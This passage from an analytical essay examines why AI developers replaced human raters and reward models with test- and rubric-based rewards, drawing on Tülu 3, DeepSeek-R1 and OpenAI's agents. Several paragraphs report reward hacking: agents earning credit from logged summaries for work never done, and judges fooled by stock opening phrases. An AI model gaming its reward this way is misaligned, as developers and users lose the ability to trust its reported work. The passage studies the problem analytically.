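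The training algorithm then moves credit from worse solutions to better ones. Suppose four of the 16 attempts pass. Without the judge, each of the four has an advantage of 0.75 (its reward minus the average, not divided by the standard deviation), for a total of 3. If the judge's ranking gives them weights of 1, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.2, their advantages become about 1.02, 0.92, 0.86 and 0.20. The total is still 3, so training rewards success as strongly as it does without the judge.

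In the training run that used tests alone, the agent's pass rate on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, fell from 58.5% to 50.2% between updates 20 and 28, and the researchers stopped the run. In the run with the judge, the rate was 62.2% at update 28. Claude Opus 5, which was not the training judge, also preferred the solutions from the second run. But it used the same five criteria as the training judge, so we can't infer from its preference whether maintainers would merge more of them.

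Claude Opus 5 took about 2,000 seconds to judge a group of 16 attempts. A judge that the team trained itself took about 600 seconds, or under 40 seconds per attempt. Such judges are slower than most tests but far faster than a human rater, who would need more than nine hours for the same group at 35 minutes per trace.

Speed is useful only if the judgements are good. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which model judges accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that began with a phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". An agent could easily learn to write such phrases during training. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that changing the order of the options or the position of the instructions can alter judges' results by as much as the improvements that papers report. They recommend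 using a program to check answers wherever one exists.

### Measuring a judge against people

Researchers usually test an automatic judge by giving it attempts that people have already labelled and counting how often its labels match theirs. Kappa is again more informative than the raw percentage. A fair test also compares the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other, as GDPval did.

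The results of such a test apply only to the attempts in the sample. Like a reward model, a judge used in training needs new human labels as the agent changes.

A judge can also repeat raters' mistakes, because people write its rubrics and developers often use human labels to choose the model and adjust its instructions. In the third Magentic-UI study, for example, participants with the ordinary display judged 73% of the answers correctly. If developers chose a judge by its agreement with those participants, one that copied all their mistakes would score 100%, while one that was always right would score only 73%.

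## Why developers moved to environment-verified rewards

Developers may have switched to automatic checks because human limits forced them to, because suitable checks already existed, or because reward models broke down under heavy training. Human raters cost more than automatic checks and lose concentration, but that does not establish why developers switched. We can compare the three explanations with what happened, because each implies something different about which tasks would have changed first and what developers would have done when no check was available.

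### Three explanations and their predictions

One explanation is that people could not judge long agent trajectories well enough. If a trace takes half an hour to read, and raters miss some of its errors and cannot see some of its side effects, their ratings make a slow and noisy reward. Both problems probably grow with the length of the task. If this explanation is right, developers would have kept human comparisons for short outputs and dropped them first on the longest tasks.

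One explanation is that many tasks already came with an answer key or tests made for another purpose. If a program can compute a reward for 2 cents, a developer has little reason to pay a rater, however good the rater is. If this explanation is right, developers should have switched first on tasks that had keys or tests, whether outputs were long or short, and later on tasks where a check was slow or had to be built.

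One explanation is that developers switched because reward models were being exploited: heavy training produces bad outputs that the reward model overrates. Suppose one output in 100,000 contains a trick that earns an undeserved high score. Raters who compare 20,000 pairs see 40,000 outputs, and have a 67% chance of never seeing the trick. A training run with five million outputs would contain it about 50 times, and each high reward would make it more common. If so, developers should have abandoned reward models first in their heaviest training runs and kept them where training was brief, again regardless of output length.

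| Explanation | Where the change should come first | What developers should do when no check exists |
|---|---|---|
| Human limits | The longest tasks | Replace people, even if the substitute is expensive |
| Available checks | Tasks with answer keys or tests | Keep people, or use the cheapest substitute that works |
| Exploited reward models | The heaviest training runs | Train briefly, and avoid rewards from any learned model |

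These explanations overlap, since developers need reward models only because people cannot rate every attempt. The failure of reward models therefore partly results from the cost of human judgement. But that cost depends on the number of attempts as well as their length. Christiano and colleagues already needed a reward model in 2017, even though a rater took only a few seconds per comparison. The claim about long trajectories therefore requires evidence that length itself made a difference.

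### What developers wrote at the time

In November 2024, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, gave the method its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They took the standard formula for training on human preferences and put a verification function $v$ where the reward model's score would normally go:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[v(x, y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big], \qquad v(x, y) = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if } y \text{ is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

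Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the response. The KL term measures how far the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, has moved from its starting point, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. Everything else in the formula stayed the same.

Lambert and colleagues used about 30,000 prompts. Half were maths problems with known answers, and half were instructions with a condition that a program can test, such as a word limit. They chose these tasks because they were relatively easy to check, and left more complex checks to later work. This fits the explanation that developers moved to these rewards because checks were available. The gains were modest. The smallest model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while a larger model stayed at 93.5%.

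Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's score to the verified reward. On GSM8K this did worse than the verified reward alone, and the average over all their benchmarks became noisier. This suggests that the learned score was a poorer guide, although noise is a different problem from exploitation. Training with the verified reward also had side effects. When they let the model move further from its starting point, its average score across benchmarks usually fell.

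A month later, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a mixed system in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It used rules to check maths answers and run tests on competition code, and a reward model to score creative writing and answers to questions that could be answered correctly in many forms. DeepSeek used rules wherever it could because it considered them "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". It also trained the reward model on examples that included the reasoning behind each score, to reduce reward hacking.

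In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek rejected learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether the models scored final answers or individual steps. They did so because they had observed that such models are open to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining a reward model takes a lot of computing and complicates the process.

Both reasons depend on the scale of training. Each update of R1-Zero, the version trained only by reinforcement learning, used 16 outputs for each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 updates, the model produced 5.3 million outputs, giving it many chances to find a weakness in its reward. The Tülu 3 project gives an idea of how much computing retraining takes. The reward model for its smallest model took 9 hours to train on eight processors, and the reinforcement learning took 65 hours on the same number. Retraining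 the reward model seven times would have nearly doubled the computing, not counting the work of collecting any new human labels.

Guo and colleagues argued that human-written examples of reasoning are hard to produce in large numbers, introduce human biases, and prevent a model from finding better methods than the ones it copies. Silver and Sutton's argument about prejudgement is similar, but it concerns ratings rather than demonstrations. When the Tülu 3 and DeepSeek teams explained their choice of reward, neither mentioned raters who lose track of long outputs.

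DeepSeek's confidence in rules has held up less well for agents than for maths. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, calls reward hacking the common failure in training research and coding agents. For instance, if a program computes the reward from a logged summary, an agent can earn credit for work it never did. Some developers now compute the reward from the actual execution. Since automatic checks can also be exploited, the exploitation of reward models explains the move to these checks only because developers expected them to resist exploitation for longer.

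### Short answers came first

Developers were already training language models with automatic checks before Tülu 3. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* traces the idea to projects from 2022 and 2023, such as STaR and TRICE, which used known answers to improve a model's reasoning. Other projects ran the model's code or checked its proofs. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) reports that research on rewards for software tasks has grown sharply since 2022, and that rewards from running code have remained the dominant kind.

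The outputs in these projects were mostly short. Tülu 3 limited responses to 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, which takes six minutes to read. For runs on GSM8K alone, the limit was half that. A rater with the answer key could compare one number in a few seconds, and most adults could judge grade-school arithmetic without a key. If raters' limits had driven the change, we would expect these tasks to be among the last where developers gave up human judgement.

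DeepSeek-R1 looks like a counterexample to the idea that developers adopted automatic checks because outputs had become too long for people to judge. R1-Zero could write up to 32,768 tokens per question, and later up to 65,536, which would take more than three hours to read. But it put its final answer to a maths problem in a marked place, so a rater with the answer key could have checked that alone. The automatic check also came before the long outputs and partly caused them. R1-Zero's responses grew steadily during training because longer reasoning led to more correct answers and nothing in the reward discouraged length.

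The order of events is strong evidence that long trajectories were not what first led developers to use automatic checks. But timing alone cannot rule out that developers had a different reason for extending the checks to agents. Developers may have adopted automatic checks for maths because answer keys were available, then used them for agents because people could not have judged agents' work in the volume that training required.

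Another reply is that short outputs can also exceed a rater's abilities. Few people can judge a solution to a competition problem, and DeepSeek trained on such problems. This is a better argument for human limits, but it concerns expertise, not length. It also doesn't apply to the easier problems in Tülu 3, and an answer key removes most of the difficulty.

None of the three explanations accounts well for why the change became widespread in 2024 and 2025. Answer keys had existed for decades, and the weaknesses of reward models were not new. Lambert adds that reinforcement learning for reasoning seems to have become workable only with the leading models from about 2024 onwards. This may be because a question gives no training signal when every attempt at it fails. R1-Zero started from a model that already solved 15.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a difficult school maths competition, and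 training raised this to 77.9%. A weaker starting model might have produced too few successes to learn from.

### Coding agents

Coding agents are the best case for checking whether length mattered, because their trajectories are long and software projects already have tests. In January 2025, though, DeepSeek had not yet applied large-scale reinforcement learning much to software engineering. Guo and colleagues explained that the evaluations took too long and slowed training. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and they did not consider this a huge improvement. They planned to run evaluations in parallel with training in later versions.

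This delay fits the explanation that developers moved to environment-verified rewards because checks were available. DeepSeek had a check for these tasks but did little reinforcement learning on them until it could make the check faster. If the main pressure had been the difficulty of human judgement, even a slow test suite should have looked attractive, because a test that runs for several minutes is still faster than a person who reads for half an hour.

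Later projects overcame the problem by running many attempts at once. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes training a coding agent on batches of 1,024 attempts, 64 at each of 16 issues. A program compiled the agent's code and ran unit tests to compute rewards "without human annotation". At 35 minutes per trace, people would have needed about 600 hours to read a single batch. The remark about annotation comes closer to naming a human limit than any other statement by developers of coding agents. It treats the absence of annotators as a benefit but does not claim that they would have judged the attempts badly.

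The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* similarly recommends basing the reward on execution when feedback from running code is easy to get. If that feedback is accurate but rare, the survey suggests adding other signals while keeping execution as the main one.

Published descriptions of several well-known models cover methods in more detail than motives. In Lambert's list of notable models from 2025, Qwen 3 follows a recipe similar to R1's. Kimi K2's developers generated agent tasks artificially and then used reinforcement learning, while GLM-4.5's developers combined reinforcement learning with repeated training on the model's own best outputs. These descriptions show how quickly the approach spread, but not whether the developers imitated DeepSeek, wanted to save money or distrusted human raters.

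### What OpenAI disclosed about its agents

OpenAI released three agents in the first half of 2025 and disclosed more about the training of some than others. Operator, released in January, uses a web browser by looking at the screen and moving a cursor. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), human trainers demonstrated how to solve tasks on a computer, and supervised learning on specialised data taught the model to read screens and click accurately. Reinforcement learning then taught it to reason, correct mistakes and adapt to unexpected events. OpenAI did not name the reward in this account, so we cannot use Operator to choose between the explanations.

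OpenAI was slightly more specific about Codex, its coding agent. In May 2025, it wrote that it had used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to produce code that "closely mirrors human style and PR [pull request] preferences" (OpenAI, 2025). The agent also learned to follow instructions precisely and to rerun tests until they passed. OpenAI therefore cared about qualities that ordinary tests miss, such as those behind many of the rejected patches in METR's study. It did not disclose whether the preferences came from human comparisons, a reward model, a rubric or the way it chose examples.

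Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, a summary of an interview, describes reinforcement learning that taught the model professional developers' "taste and preferences", including how to write a good description of a change. OpenAI's later announcement of a successor, *Introducing upgrades to Codex*, listed training tasks that included building projects from scratch, large reorganisations of code and code reviews. Tests can confirm that reorganised code still works, but they cannot easily measure whether the new structure is better, so it seems unlikely that tests alone provided the reward for all of these tasks.

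A more general reason is available only second-hand, from Web Directions' *From GPT-4.1 to 5.1*, which summarises a conversation with Josh McGrath, who works on training at OpenAI. According to the summary, training on human feedback and training on verifiable rewards use the same kind of algorithm and differ mainly in how far developers can trust the signal. Developers can trust a check of whether a number solves an equation, but human preferences are harder to verify. This fits both the explanation from exploited reward models and the broader claim that raters make mistakes. The summary doesn't mention the length of what raters have to read, and it may not reflect McGrath's own emphasis.

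### Research reports

Long tasks that come with no check are the hardest cases to explain by the availability of checks. If developers had favored checks only because they already existed, they would have kept using human raters on these tasks.

Like WebGPT, OpenAI's deep research agent searches the web and writes an answer with sources. It spends 5 to 30 minutes on a question, according to Inference by Sequoia's *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford*, and returns a full report. No simple program can decide whether such a report is good.

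Contractors had compared WebGPT's answers, but in 2025 OpenAI used a model to judge its deep research agent. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes some training tasks with known answers that a program could grade, and more open-ended tasks with rubrics. The judge, a model that reasons before giving its verdict, graded the agent's responses against the answers or rubrics. People may well have written the rubrics, but they did not grade each response.

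The length of the trajectory does not explain why OpenAI stopped using human comparisons when the task became longer, because WebGPT's raters judged only the finished answer and its quotes, and the deep research grader also assessed responses. Human limits might still explain the change through the length of the report, since a rater needs much longer to check several thousand words than a short answer. OpenAI did write that longer and more nuanced answers were "more difficult to grade at scale", but this was about safety evaluations, not training rewards.

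OpenAI also had a much better model to use as a judge in 2025 than in 2021. In 2021, it could use either people or a reward model trained on their comparisons. By 2025, a language model could read a report and a rubric and decide whether the report met each item. This was cheaper than using human raters, so it would have been tempting even if they had been just as good at judging reports as they were at judging WebGPT's answers.

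OpenAI's use of a model judge counts somewhat against the explanation that developers moved away from reward models because they were exploited, since learned judges can also fail under heavy training. But a judge given a rubric or a known answer has less to decide than a reward model that must predict general human preference. A judge that checks whether a report gives the right date is harder to fool than one that decides which report people would like more. OpenAI may have hoped that this was enough protection.

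OpenAI's deep research team has said that it had seen models trained on maths, science and coding improve in other areas too, and wondered what would happen if it trained directly on everyday tasks such as web browsing. OpenAI used the same reinforcement learning methods for deep research as for o1, its first reasoning model. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, also a summary of an interview, adds that an agent trained this way can handle work that rigid rules cannot capture. This explains why the team trained a model instead of writing a fixed sequence of steps, but not who or what should judge the results.

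Some developers of open research agents train them on questions that require a lot of searching but have a short, known answer, instead of grading their reports. They hope the skill carries over to writing reports. Because these developers changed the task to suit the check, their choice supports particularly well the explanation that developers moved to environment-verified rewards because checks were available.

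A three-person OpenAI team reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad without using software that verifies formal proofs, although such software already existed. The team instead used general reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes this approach as a deliberate alternative to formal verification tools. Developers therefore don't always want to use an existing check, perhaps because it can restrict how a model writes and which problems it can attempt.

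### Office work and screen-operating agents

Office tasks have no single equivalent of a test suite. *Reward Engine* (2026) covers tasks such as reconciling spreadsheets and drafting reports from mixed files, which can have many acceptable results. Its example is a weekly report that gives a completion rate of 92%, although the rows in the source data give 78%. A program that only checks whether the report exists would accept it. A model judge asked for an overall impression might accept it too, because presentation can influence its judgment.

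A careful person could catch the mistake by recalculating the rate from the rows. A program could too, but only if someone had written that check for this particular report. *Reward Engine* proposes that the agent first work out the requirements any acceptable result must meet, then use them to criticise its attempts and choose the best. This would reduce the work of writing checks by hand. However, the paper's experiments do not cover reinforcement learning, so they do not show whether such a reward would remain reliable under heavy training.

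Developers of agents that operate a screen have also looked for substitutes for people. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes ZeroGUI, which combines the scores of several model judgements and needs no human labour to build its training tasks. Another system, VAGEN, uses a judge that can take actions, such as running a command, to find out what the agent changed. This addresses the problem of unseen effects, but the judges it replaces are models that only look at the record, so VAGEN's developers were responding to a weakness of model judges, not human raters.

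Across these examples, developers mostly chose rubrics, model judges or easier tasks over human ratings of each attempt. They may have done so because human judgement was too expensive or too slow, or because they thought it unreliable. To tell which, we would want evidence that a developer had compared the same agent trained on each kind of reward, or had at least measured human ratings of the agent's attempts and rejected them as inaccurate. No developer reports such a test in the statements described here.

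In GDPval, OpenAI recommended experts over its own automated grader for evaluating professional work. If OpenAI considers experts the better judges of finished work but trains with model judges, the most likely reason is that experts cost too much or take too long. This evidence is indirect, because GDPval was about evaluation, not training, and appeared after deep research.

### Where preferences remain

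Developers still train models on human preferences. Lambert writes that models trained heavily on verifiable rewards "still utilize large amounts of RLHF". In Tülu 3, training on preferences came just before training on verified rewards. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* reports that preference-based rewards are the fastest-growing kind in software, though from a smaller base than execution-based rewards.

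DeepSeek-R1 shows how developers limit the risk. Its second round of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 updates and used the preference reward model only in the last 400. Guo and colleagues found that training for longer on this reward could lead to reward hacking. For tasks without a reliable signal, they generally had people create examples for supervised learning and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred updates. This is almost exactly what one would expect if models learn to exploit reward models.

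The brief training on preferences seems to have helped. In the second round, R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well a model responds to ordinary requests, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, while its score on AIME 2024 rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The second round also included more training on verified rewards, so the preference training may not account for all of the improvement. AlpacaEval also uses a model to compare responses, so it measures what people like only indirectly.

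Many of these "human" preferences did not come directly from people. For R1's helpfulness reward, DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of responses four times, and the researchers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. At WebGPT's pace of 10 minutes per comparison, people would have needed 11,000 hours to judge each pair once. The responses answered ordinary questions, and the reward model judged only the final summary, not the reasoning. DeepSeek used a model even though people can compare such responses without much trouble, which is some of the clearest evidence that developers replace human raters for reasons other than the length of the work.

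*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a similar division of labour. Human annotators checked the accuracy of a fixed set of training examples for writing, role-play and simple questions. Reinforcement learning needed continuous feedback, and DeepSeek considered hand-written rules impractical in general areas, so it used repeated votes by DeepSeek-V3 itself, guided by written principles.

### How much each explanation accounts for

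To weigh the explanations, we can ask what developers would have done if one of the obstacles had not existed.

For maths and competition code, developers would have chosen automatic checking even if human raters were perfect. At ten seconds each, judging R1-Zero's 5.3 million outputs would take a person nearly 15,000 hours, while a program could match the answers at almost no cost. Developers would probably have chosen the program even if reward models had been impossible to exploit, because an answer key is cheaper and more accurate. The available check is therefore enough to explain the choice here. Exploitation explains DeepSeek's narrower decision not to add a learned reward for the quality of the reasoning.

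For coding agents, the availability of automatic checks again explains most of the change. Running tests would cost less and scale better than human review even if people could read a trajectory in a minute without missing anything. But human limits matter more here than they do for maths, because they rule out the main alternative, which is to have engineers review every attempt in a batch of 1,024 to catch what tests miss. These limits may explain why developers kept relying on tests after their faults became well known, though not why developers adopted tests.

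The case that human limits drove the shift away from human raters is strongest for research reports and office work. These tasks had no ready-made check, so developers had to write rubrics and rely on imperfect judges. Many would surely have preferred experts who could grade each report accurately in a few seconds. But this argument is mainly about the cost and speed of human judgement. The developers' statements give little support to the stronger claim that people judged these reports too inaccurately to be useful, or that long traces confused them.

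Developers still use human preferences to reward style and helpfulness, because nobody can write a test for a pleasant reply, but they do so only late in training and briefly. The best explanation for this restriction is that models learn to exploit reward models. The limits of human judgment would not explain it, since people can judge short replies.

These conclusions rely on what developers chose to publish. According to *Autonomous Research Agents*, developers of research agents typically release the model and its training data but not a version of the reward that others can rerun. OpenAI disclosed even less about Operator and Codex. The fullest explanations come from the Tülu 3 and DeepSeek teams, who trained models mostly on maths and short code. Laboratories with larger budgets and longer tasks may have had other reasons for the move. A laboratory that paid people to rate agents' traces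 and then gave up would have had little incentive to publish the failure, so the lack of such reports is only weak evidence that this never happened.
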